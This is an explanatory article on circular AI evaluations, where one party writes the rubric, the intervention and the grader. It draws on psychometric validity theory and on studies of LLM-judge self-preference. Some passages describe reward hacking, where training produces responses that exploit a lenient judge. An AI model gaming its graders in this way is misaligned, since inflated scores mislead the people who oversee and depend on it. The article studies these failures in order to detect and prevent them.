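# Circularity in AI evaluation: when the same party writes the rubric, the intervention and the grader

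## The three roles in an evaluation, and how they come to be shared

An AI evaluation tests how well a system does something, such as answering medical questions or admitting what it does not know. Every evaluation has three parts. The rubric sets out the criteria for a good output, the intervention is the system or change being tested, and the grader applies the rubric to the outputs. An evaluation is circular when the intervention, or its maker, also helped to define or apply the rubric. This happens easily in AI research, where one team often supplies all three parts and one language model may do much of the work in each.

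In an invented example, a team has a chatbot that sounds equally sure of everything, and wants it to express uncertainty well. The team debates what that means and writes ten criteria, including that the chatbot should state its confidence, mention what would change the answer, and give the user a way to check it. From the same notes, someone writes a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, telling it to do all three. The team collects answers to a set of test questions with and without the new prompt, and has a language model score both sets against the ten criteria.

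Suppose one test question is how long an opened jar of pesto keeps in the refrigerator. Without the new prompt, the chatbot answers "five days". With it, the chatbot answers that five days is likely, that it is fairly confident but not certain, that shop-bought pesto may last longer, and that the label will have the answer. The grading model receives the question, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met", once for each of ten criteria. A program then scores the answer by counting the criteria it met. The long answer scores well and the short one badly. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical chatbots, grades answers in much the same way. *MEDIC* (2024) reprints its grading instructions, which ask for an explanation and a true-or-false value for each rubric item.

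The ten criteria are the rubric, the system prompt is the intervention, and the grading model is the grader. The score rose because the chatbot followed the system prompt. Nobody checked whether five days is correct, whether the chatbot is right as often as its stated confidence implies, or whether people who read the longer answer make better decisions about old pesto. The chatbot may have improved, but the team can't tell from this score.

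### Language models as graders

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) describes three common formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two outputs and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it scores a single output on a fixed numeric scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no to each criterion on a list, as in the pesto example. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which output comes first, and numeric scores are hard to calibrate. Yes-or-no items avoid both problems, but they make the result depend heavily on who chose the items.

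*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to education, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of quality into explicit criteria. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Most teams can't call on that many experts, and many now ask a language model to draft the criteria.

Model judges spread because the alternatives were poor or expensive. Older automatic metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference answer, which works badly when a good answer can take many forms, and no answer key exists for a criterion such as "expresses uncertainty well". People can grade such answers, but slowly. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had three administrative assistants each grade 47 student essays,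 which took about five hours and cost $300 per person. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for about 19 cents, and came slightly closer to the experts' grades. Three assistants is a tiny sample, and the comparison needed existing expert grades, but these limits are unlikely to account for a cost difference of more than a thousandfold.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation. LLM judges appeared in under 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found a steeper fall for papers on long-form text at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. About two-thirds of those papers included human evaluation in 2023, compared with 44% in 2025. But after adjusting for year, task and venue,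 Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as other papers to report human evaluation, which suggests that LLM judges did not simply replace human evaluators.

More worryingly, only 16% of the 2025 papers in that sample compared the judge's scores with human ones. In those that did, agreement was moderately high for overall quality, but median correlations were near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, the kind of narrow criteria that make up a rubric. Such checks are also uncommon in research on measuring models' uncertainty, the field closest to the invented case. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers, of which 61 used an automated judge to decide whether answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 had validated the judge against people.

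An unchecked judge could mislead the chatbot team in either direction. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) had a Llama 3 model compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5. The judge picked GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedging phrases to those answers without changing their content, the share fell to 22.8%. Newer judges may not behave like this. But a judge that penalizes hedging would probably mark the new system prompt down if it had no rubric. Given the team's ten criteria, it might well mark the same prompt up, so the verdict would depend on criteria the team wrote.

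### Four ways of sharing a role

The three roles are most loosely tied when one company or research group writes the rubric, builds the intervention and runs the grader, perhaps with different people and models doing each job. A team can only test for what it has thought of. If nobody on the team worried about the chatbot being confidently wrong, both the system prompt and the rubric will omit that concern. Scores will also drift upwards, without anyone making a dishonest decision, if the team reconsiders its criteria only after a disappointing score.

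The roles are more closely tied when they share a text. In the chatbot case, the rubric and the system prompt nearly paraphrase each other. This seems to be ordinary practice, as *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns that in most setups the judging prompt closely mirrors the prompt that generated the output. A rubric can also be used in training. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earn a high reward, and Chen and colleagues describe how rubrics, first used to score finished outputs, became a source of that reward. If the trained model then scores highly on the same rubric, that shows the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the rubric was good.

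A rising score from the judge used in training may not even show that the training worked. In an experiment in *MetaRubric* (2026), the training reward kept rising while scores from a panel of three stronger judges, on separate test questions, fell. The training judge had been giving high marks on criteria that called for information the answers did not contain. Human graders do not remove the circularity if they work from the same rubric. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) used one 21-item rubric both to improve its system and to structure the human ratings, and it acknowledges that blinding the raters does not resolve the circularity. This can happen without bad faith, because it seems sensible to test a system on what it was trained to do and to reuse a carefully written rubric.

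Sometimes a single model fills several roles. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web pages into AI search answers, rates the risk of circularity highest when one model generates the rewritten page, the response and the score. The most obvious problem is that the model has the same blind spots in every role. If it has learned something false about pesto, it will write the false answer and then approve it. Models acting as judges also tend to overrate their own outputs, which researchers call self-preference.

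The model may also supply the rubric. *Geist in the Machine* (2026), a study of AI tutoring, produced the first version of its rubric by repeatedly prompting Anthropic's model Claude. That version had 14 dimensions for the tutor but left out factual accuracy, which every framework in the study's later literature review included. By the study's own account, the rubric reflected Claude's implicit idea of good tutoring rather than criteria that education researchers had validated. Teams usually end up with one model in several roles because they picked the best model they could get for each.

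Shared ancestry is the hardest tie to see. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) considers a student model that learns from text generated by another model, and describes three ways the generator may be related to the judge. They may be the same model, one may be fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or both may belong to one family, such as different sizes of GPT, with a similar design and overlapping training data. In each case the student can pick up the generator's habits of style, format and wording, and a related judge may reward those habits as if they were quality. Li and colleagues define the bias as present when the related judge gives the student a higher average score than an unrelated judge that is equally good at assessing quality.

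That comparison needs an unrelated judge, but a wholly unrelated one may not exist. Pombal and colleagues think most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or through distillation (training one model on another's outputs). How to measure this relatedness is an open question. Since most developers do not disclose their training data, a team can choose a judge from a different company and still unknowingly pick one related to its own system.

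A whole field can end up in the same position. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, traces how this happens with search systems. Researchers find that an LLM judge agrees with people about the systems available at the time. Builders then use similar judges inside their systems to rank documents or filter training data, and human graders confirm that the systems improve. But the new systems now incorporate the judge's own signal, and the earlier comparison with people did not include systems like that. Dietz compares this to defining the relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a classic keyword-search method, which would give BM25 a perfect score. According to *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, switching to another judge helps less than one might hope, because judges from different families still share training text and builders can optimise against any automated safeguard.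 The point about optimisation seems right about what builders could do over several years, but it is a weaker objection to a single study that did not use the second judge during development.

### Leakage and gaming

Circularity is different from leakage, though people often confuse them. Leakage occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering the answers. Writing new questions fixes leakage, but it would not fix the chatbot team's circularity, because the answers would still follow the system prompt and the grader would still check for what the prompt specifies.

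Gaming is more closely related to circularity. A system games a score when it earns points in a way its makers did not intend, such as by tampering with a test or writing whatever a particular judge is known to like. In pure circularity, the system does what its makers intended, but they may not have intended the right thing. Gaming can be deliberate, but it need not be. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines reward hacking, the usual name for gaming during training, as a model learning to cater to the preferences of its training judge. To detect it, the researchers grade each answer with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and check whether the two score curves diverge during training. A fixed bias in either judge shifts its curve by a constant, so it cannot make the curves diverge.

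This is a sensible way to catch gaming, but it would miss a good deal of circularity because both judges mark the same criteria. If a criterion rewards the wrong thing, both judges will mark it as met, the curves will stay together, and both scores will be too high. Gaming and circularity can also occur together. In *MetaRubric*, a lax judge gave marks for absent content, and training on the rubric rewarded responses that benefited from that laxity.

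A circular result can still be true. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a question-answering system on a rubric reward, then tested whether the gains came from gaming its own evaluation. Two judges from other model families rescored the answers without the rubric and ranked the methods in the same order. The new judges were still language models, and they agreed with the original result more on direction than on size, but the check could have contradicted that result.

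The difference between an intervention's gain on the shared measure and its gain on an independent one would show how much results of this kind overstate. The chatbot team has measured only the first gain. To measure the second, it needs criteria from people who have never seen the system prompt, and a grader with as little connection to the chatbot as it can find.

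## What makes a measurement valid, and how shared roles can inflate a result

The chatbot team wanted its chatbot to express uncertainty well, but it measured how many of ten criteria the chatbot's answers met. Psychologists have worried about this kind of gap between a quality and its measure since at least the 1950s, because they too measure qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, which they call constructs. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that people are thought to have and that their test performance is assumed to reflect. Expressing uncertainty well is a construct in much the same sense, although the attribute belongs to a chatbot.

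### Testing a test

An employer who uses a block-handling test to hire workers can check the test by comparing scores with later output, and need not care what else it measures. Researchers measuring a construct have no such outcome to compare scores with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that they write down a theory of how the construct relates to things people can observe, called a nomological network, and then test whether its predictions hold.

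Their example is a test whose scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, but barely correlate with social class or career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

The chatbot team could make similar predictions. If its ten criteria capture good expression of uncertainty, chatbots that score higher should be right about as often as their stated confidence implies, and they should mislead readers less often. The team has made no such predictions, so no result could count against its rubric. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation," and the team has only a plausible explanation of why its criteria are sensible.

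Their paper discusses a case close to the chatbot one. Suppose coaching raises pupils' scores on a test of intellectual ability. The test is a reasonable measure of that ability if the pupils also do better in school, and a poor one if only their test scores rise. The system prompt is unusually direct coaching, since it nearly paraphrases the mark scheme. The team therefore can't tell from the higher score whether the coaching improved anything beyond the score, and has to look for evidence outside the test.

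Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to say how valid a test is. They imagined a creativity test that correlates at .40 with arithmetic knowledge and at .60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If creativity has nothing to do with arithmetic, at least 16% of the reliable variation in the test is irrelevant, while the laboratory problem suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but the chatbot team could make a similar estimate in an afternoon. If its rubric scores correlated at .70 with answer length, about half of their variation would overlap with length, and the team would have to argue that length is part of expressing uncertainty well.

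A rubric written by a system's maker may also rest on a theory that other people don't share. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean attacking people and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will not convince the other. Someone who rejects the theory behind a test has to validate the test again under their own theory. For example, a customer may think that a chatbot expresses uncertainty well when its "80% sure" answers are right 80% of the time. If the team's score is based on a different definition, the customer learns nothing about this from it, however carefully the team computed it.

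A rough rubric written by one team can still have value, and it could improve the way thermometers did. Cronbach and Meehl noted that people first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the sense of touch, and now trust thermometers more than touch. But that trust came from regularities that did not depend on touch, such as similar melting points for different samples of the same material. A rubric has no such support if it has only succeeded with a system built to satisfy it.

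### Agreement between different methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about courtesy measures both how courteous people are and how they respond to questionnaires. Ratings have the same problem. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at .63 with ratings of their voices, presumably because raters who liked a teacher scored that teacher higher on everything, which psychologists call a halo effect.

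Campbell and Fiske asked for two kinds of evidence to separate the trait being measured from the effects of the method. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means that a test does not agree too closely with tests of other traits. Researchers can check both by measuring several traits with several methods and putting all the correlations in a table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

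The results from published studies were mostly bad. In data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, so sharing a method mattered far more than sharing a trait. In another study of 125 people, observers rated popularity and expansiveness (roughly, liking many other people) as part of the same task, and the two ratings correlated at .84 in group discussions and .73 in role play. When the two measures came from separate tasks, the correlations were .47 and .32.

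A language model that marks ten criteria is in a similar position to those observers. The chatbot team sends it one criterion at a time, which probably helps, but the same model still marks the same answer ten times. If it tends to give higher marks to long, careful-sounding answers, that bias can affect all ten marks. The team could check for this by having the model score the answers for something unrelated, such as friendliness. If the prompted answers gained just as much on friendliness, the rubric would probably be measuring how good the answers seem overall.

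Campbell and Fiske also distinguished reliability from validity. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods that are as different as possible. They saw independence as a matter of degree. Running the same judge twice tests reliability. Giving the same rubric to another company's model is a slightly more demanding test, but most of the method is unchanged. Giving the chatbot's answers to people who have to decide whether to eat the pesto, and counting their mistakes, would be much closer to a test of validity.

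### Irrelevant marks and contaminated criteria

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a test can go wrong. The test can leave out part of the construct, or its scores can reflect things outside it. The chatbot team's rubric probably does both, since it omits whether the answer is correct and gives marks for set phrases.

Features unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can make it too hard, as when a history exam requires advanced reading skills, or too easy. Messick's examples of the second problem include a reading test whose passage some pupils already know, and a sight-reading exam in which a musician is given a piece they have already practised. The musician may be excellent at sight-reading, but their score isn't good evidence of it. A chatbot whose system prompt lists the marking criteria has had the same kind of help. Messick thought that a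 theory of the construct should guide both the choice of tasks and the scoring rubric. This is difficult if the rubric and the intervention both come from one page of notes.

He also warned that people will disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belong in a test of broader mathematical competence. The chatbot team could reasonably say that telling users how to check an answer is part of expressing uncertainty well. That may be right, but a high score on the team's own rubric isn't evidence for it.

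In personnel psychology, the problem most like circular evaluation is called criterion contamination. To find out whether a hiring test works, psychologists compare its scores with a later measure of job performance, called the criterion. The criterion is contaminated when something irrelevant affects it. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decision-making. The rating may agree with the test because the employee makes good decisions, or because the supervisor knew the score.

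The idea of contamination goes back to Brogden and Taylor (1950). *The theory and classification of criterion bias* also covers criteria that omit something important, weight their parts wrongly, or use units of unequal size. Contamination does not always favour the thing under test. If a chatbot rubric gave marks for British spelling, and both versions of the chatbot used it equally often, the marks would add noise without creating a gain. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) notes that contamination is most serious when the irrelevant factor is correlated with the predictor. In a circular evaluation that correlation can be very high, because the same people put the same features into the intervention and the rubric.

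The US Code of Federal Regulations calls for safeguards in hiring and promotion so that scores from a selection procedure do not influence the judgments about employees that later serve as the criterion. An AI team following the same principle would not show its system prompt to whoever writes and applies the rubric.

Even careful researchers break this rule when following it is inconvenient. In Campbell and Fiske's largest dataset, of 124 trainee psychologists, assessment staff saw the trainees' ratings of themselves and each other before rating the trainees. Staff and teammate ratings of assertiveness correlated at .71, while self-ratings and teammate ratings correlated at .46. Campbell and Fiske doubted that the staff had been much influenced, since the staff had plenty of other evidence. Still, they put most weight on the comparison between self-ratings and teammate ratings, which were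 entirely separate.

### A simple model of an inflated gain

These ideas fit into a simple model. When a team changes its system and the score rises, the rise has up to three parts:

observed gain = real gain + rubric gain + grader gain

The real gain is the improvement in the construct. The rubric gain comes from features that earn marks on this rubric but do not reflect the construct. The grader gain comes from any extra leniency towards the changed system's outputs. Equal leniency towards every answer would cancel out when the two systems are compared.

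Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot's average score on the ten-point rubric rises from 4.0 to 7.5. Of that rise, 0.5 points reflect a real improvement, because the chatbot has become slightly better at flagging answers that are likely to be wrong. About 2.5 points come from three features that the system prompt asks for, such as a stated level of confidence. The chatbot now adds these whether or not they help anyone, so answers that met the three matching criteria 10% of the time before the change meet them 93% of the time afterwards, with no benefit to users in this example. The remaining 0.5 points arise because the judge scores borderline criteria in the new answers too generously.

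0.5 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 3.5

The team sees only the 3.5. It would see the same number if the whole gain were real, or if the chatbot had got worse by 0.5 points and the rubric gain were 3.5. To tell these cases apart, it needs to score the same two sets of answers with an independent rubric and an independent grader as well as its own. Combining the two rubrics with the two graders produces four gains:

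| | Team's own grader | Independent grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Team's own rubric** | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| **Independent rubric** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Changing the grader lowers the gain by 0.5 in either row, which is the grader gain. Changing the rubric lowers it by 2.5 in either column, which is the rubric gain. The real gain is the 0.5 that remains when both are independent. In this example the team reported seven times its real gain, and a new grader alone would have removed only a sixth of the excess. These proportions depend on the invented numbers. Researchers in education, medicine and psychotherapy have measured how much larger effects appear when makers use their own measures, but there is much less evidence for AI systems.

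The calculation assumes that the parts add up, but they may not. The team's grader may be lenient mainly about vague criteria, such as whether an answer "acknowledges its limits", and have little room for leniency on an independent rubric that measures correctness. The gain in the lower-left cell might then be 0.6, not 1.0. Changing the grader would still remove 0.5 points under the team's rubric but only 0.1 under the independent one, so the other 0.4 would come from the combination of the team's rubric and grader. Detecting this requires all four cells. Experiments that put one model in several roles suggest that such compounding happens.

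The model also assumes that the independent rubric is valid, which is harder to check. Outsiders may have read the same articles about good hedging as the team and reward the same stock phrases, so some of the rubric gain would be counted as real. Or they may care only about correct answers and miss an improvement in how the chatbot conveys doubt, so a real gain would be counted as inflation. A team that does badly on an outsider's rubric can fairly object that it missed a real gain, but the objection is more convincing if the team said beforehand which outside measures it would accept.

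One point on the team's rubric may be easier to earn than one point on the outsiders' rubric, which is the unequal-units problem in Brogden and Taylor's classification. Researchers usually deal with this by dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives an effect size. This helps, but if scores on one rubric vary a lot for unrelated reasons, the same improvement will look smaller on that rubric.

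### Why a better experiment does not solve the problem

Random assignment can't separate the rubric gain from the real gain, because the system prompt causes both. If the chatbot team assigned questions at random to the old and new versions, it would rule out the possibility that the new version got easier questions. If the score still rose, the system prompt would be the likely cause, but the rise could come from either kind of gain or both.

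A larger sample would not help either. Suppose the team assigns 100 questions to each version, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 2.9 to 4.1. With 10,000 questions per version, it would narrow to between 3.4 and 3.6. The real gain of 0.5 is outside both intervals, so the larger study would make the team more confident in the wrong number. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that rejecting the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no difference or relationship, "does not finish the job" of construct validation.

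Agreement between graders can be misleading. Two people asked whether an answer "gives the user a way to check it" will both notice the sentence about the label on the jar and agree almost every time. They would probably agree less about whether the answer conveys the right amount of doubt. A team that revises its rubric to improve agreement may therefore replace important but difficult questions with easy, unimportant ones. Similarly, hiding which version produced each answer stops graders from favouring a version because of its name, but the text still contains the stated confidence and the suggestion to read the label, which still earn marks.

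Repeating the whole study would probably produce the same gain. Replication Index (2019), a blog about research methods in psychology, argues that even a successful, replicable test of a theory can support a false conclusion if the measures lack construct validity. Psychologists have spent much of the past fifteen years studying whether their findings replicate, but a replication that reuses the original measure does not show whether that measure is valid.

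These precautions are still worth taking. Without them, the 3.5-point gain might be due to chance or easier questions. They establish that the two versions score differently on this rubric, but more data of the same kind will not show what the rubric measures.

### How often AI researchers check what they measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language model benchmarks, provides the best evidence on current practice. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a way of scoring them. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened the titles and abstracts, leaving 522. In a check on 50 papers, the model wrongly dropped one of the nine that belonged. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining papers,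 kept 445, and answered questions about how each benchmark defined, tested and scored what it was meant to measure.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, meaning that other researchers would define the concept differently. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem with concepts such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% of papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and the reviewers counted modest arguments as evidence, such as pointing out that the tasks came from real coding work.

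A stricter standard would require comparing benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as doctors using the model at work. The reviewers recorded such a comparison for only 23 of the 445 benchmarks, and classed another 119 as realistic in themselves. These figures are approximate, because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (an average of .52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Still, a great many codes would have to be wrong for the true share with such a comparison to be large.

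Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out.
2. Measure that phenomenon and nothing else.
3. Choose tasks that represent the full range of cases.
4. Acknowledge the limits of any reused dataset.
5. Prepare for test questions leaking into training data.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
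8. Justify the claim to construct validity.

The advice to measure nothing else is the most relevant to the chatbot team. Bean and colleagues warn that many benchmarks also test general abilities, such as following instructions, and suggest measuring those abilities separately. The chatbot team's rubric may measure little besides instruction following. The team could test this by writing a system prompt that requires the same three features but tells the chatbot to choose its confidence level at random. If the score rose almost as much as it did with the original prompt, that would be strong evidence that the rubric mostly measures instruction following.

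None of the eight recommendations concerns who wrote the test, probably because a typical benchmark paper introduces a test and runs it on models that other people built. Most of these benchmarks had answer keys; 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring, and 17.1% used an LLM judge. Exact matching leaves little room for a grader's leniency, but it does not ensure that the questions are the right ones. Validation was patchy even under these relatively favourable conditions. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review or the rubrics that teams write for their own systems, and these are probably no better validated.

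Benchmarks can become circular over time even when their creators have no stake in the result. Bean and colleagues note that when many researchers try to improve on the same benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit it. This can happen even if nobody sees the test questions in advance. A team that tries twenty system prompts and keeps the one with the highest rubric score is doing the same thing on a small scale, and will select for fit to the rubric along with real improvement.

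### Putting numbers on construct validity

Convergent and discriminant validity are hard to test in language models. A mathematics benchmark should agree more with other mathematics benchmarks than with a history quiz, but strong models do well on almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier study of 591 models in which the average correlation between different benchmarks was .73, and a single general factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. Two benchmarks can therefore agree closely without measuring any specific skill in common.

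*Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to deal with this. The study asked whether a translated version of MMLU, a widely used English test of knowledge, can stand in for tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. Across 29 models, agreement between the translated and native rankings ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then checked whether the translated score still helped predict the native score after accounting for each model's size and general ability in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, the evidence was marginal in two, and there was no significant benefit for a test of facts about Sweden.

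They call this proxy validity and distinguish it from construct validity because it compares two observable tests rather than a test and a hidden quality. But their result also illustrates Campbell and Fiske's problem. The Swedish test was the only one about narrowly national facts that also required models to write their own answers rather than choose from a list. It differed from the translated test in both content and method, so the researchers could not fully separate the two explanations.

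Kearns goes further and tries to estimate the hidden abilities themselves. Psychologists often do this with a latent factor model, which treats each test score as a weighted sum of a few abilities plus error. If two tests both depend heavily on one ability and a third does not, that is evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. When applied to language models, however, this method tends to find an "ability" that mostly reflects model size. Computer scientists have a separate method that predicts scores from size but ignores measurement error. Kearns combines the two in a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. On public leaderboard results, this model fitted better than the standard factor model once the fit measure allowed for complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tests better than the size-based method.

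This is promising for public leaderboards, which have results from many models on many tests. It would do little for the chatbot team, which has two versions of one chatbot and one rubric. Such models are also risky to use on circular evaluations. If ten tests all used the same judge, the judge's preferences would affect every score, and a factor model could easily represent those preferences as an ability. Campbell and Fiske's advice to use several methods would apply before anyone fitted the model.

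Kearns also gives reasons to doubt that tools built for people will transfer neatly to AI. A sample of people can represent a larger population, but it is less clear what a sample of language models represents, because companies tend to release the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of available models changes quickly. These are good reasons to be careful with the statistics, but they have less bearing on the older and simpler principle of checking a test against something other than itself.

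### Evaluation as social science

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) make the most general argument for borrowing from psychology and related fields. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement challenge because concepts such as reasoning or harm are abstract, disputed and tied to how people live. Social scientists have had the same difficulty with concepts like democracy and media bias for over fifty years.

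Their framework has four levels. A background concept is the broad set of meanings people attach to a term. A systematized concept is one explicit definition that states what observable things would count as signs of the concept. Measurement instruments are tools such as annotation guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. Measurements are the scores these tools produce.

The paper's running example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers would first decide which groups to consider and what "demeaning" means. They might then list linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, and define the score as the number of times these patterns occur. They would only then write instructions for annotators and decide whether the annotators should be linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers. A colleague might notice that the list omits common slurs, which is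 a problem with the definition that better annotators would not fix.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), observes that machine learning researchers "appear to jump straight from background concepts to measurement instruments". The chatbot team did roughly this when it went from a debate to ten criteria without settling on a definition that anyone could dispute. An outsider who disagrees must infer the team's definition from the criteria and the judge's instructions.

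Wallach and colleagues think that separating the definition from the measurement tools would let more people take part, including users, policymakers and members of affected groups. This seems right, and it is relevant to circularity. Few chatbot users could say whether a judging prompt is well written, but many could read a definition of "expresses uncertainty well" and ask why it leaves out accuracy. However, the framework doesn't require a team to consult them, so a developer could write an excellent definition, build its system and rubric from it, and never show it to anyone outside.

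Wallach and colleagues also list seven kinds of evidence about validity. The weakest is face validity, which means that a measure looks reasonable. They call it inherently subjective and say it needs support from other evidence, such as agreement with other measures or success in predicting later outcomes. The chatbot team's ten criteria look reasonable, but the team has no other evidence yet that they are valid.

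Social science is an imperfect model. Psychologists had good definitions of validity by the time Campbell and Fiske collected examples from their field, but often failed to apply them, partly because measuring a trait in several ways takes far more work than measuring it in one. The typical example showed more influence from the method than from the trait. AI researchers can add a second measure more easily, since they can store a system's outputs and score them again with another rubric or grader, while psychologists usually had to bring their subjects back.

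## Experiments on models that grade their own answers

Suppose the chatbot team grades answers with the same model that runs its chatbot, and the model scores the chatbot's answers above a rival's. The model may be favouring its own writing, or the chatbot's answers may be better. A strong model should rate its own answers highly, so those ratings are evidence of bias only if they are higher than the quality of the answers justifies.

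In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had language models judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to prefer their own summaries, and those better at recognising their own summaries preferred them more strongly. This suggested that a judge might favour its own work because it recognises it. But the study measured self-preference as the gap between a judge's scores for its own summaries and for other models' summaries, and an unbiased judge that wrote better summaries would show the same gap.

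### Accounting for quality

The most obvious solution is to ask people how good the answers are. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had trained annotators rate them on six qualities, such as completeness. The same nine models then scored the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers assumed that:

judge's score = judge's leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias

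The self-bias term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term applies only when a related model wrote it. If a judge scores its own answer 0.25 points higher than an unrelated model's answer with the same human rating, its self-bias is 0.25. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

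This method depends on good human ratings. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because most answers got similar marks. If a judge's scores reflect a real difference in quality that the annotators missed, the regression will count that difference as bias.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human judges with three models from other families and treated their combined verdict as the truth. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The three reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen slightly underrated itself, even though it rated itself higher than Llama did. People agreed with the reference verdict on 74 of the 100 comparisons checked, which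 is decent but leaves plenty of room for error when the bias is only a few percentage points.

By this measure, the smallest models were the most biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14B version. But a judge that picked answers at random would choose its own half the time. If Qwen2.5-0.5B deserved to win only 8% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, random picking would produce a gap of 42 points without any favouritism.

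Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, guarded against this by first checking whether each judge could tell a clearly good answer from a clearly worse one. Seven of their 20 models got fewer than 80% of these comparisons right. The researchers then paired answers of equal quality, defined as those that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer from such a pair, whichever answer came first, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons between two other models' answers.

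LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Of the 13 models that passed the initial check, six favoured themselves, five favoured other models, and two showed no clear preference. The main weakness is the matching of answers into "equal" pairs. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, so some pairs probably were not equal. The baseline also doesn't seem to separate favouritism from taste. A judge that writes and likes numbered lists will often choose its own answer, even if it would choose anyone else's list just as readily.

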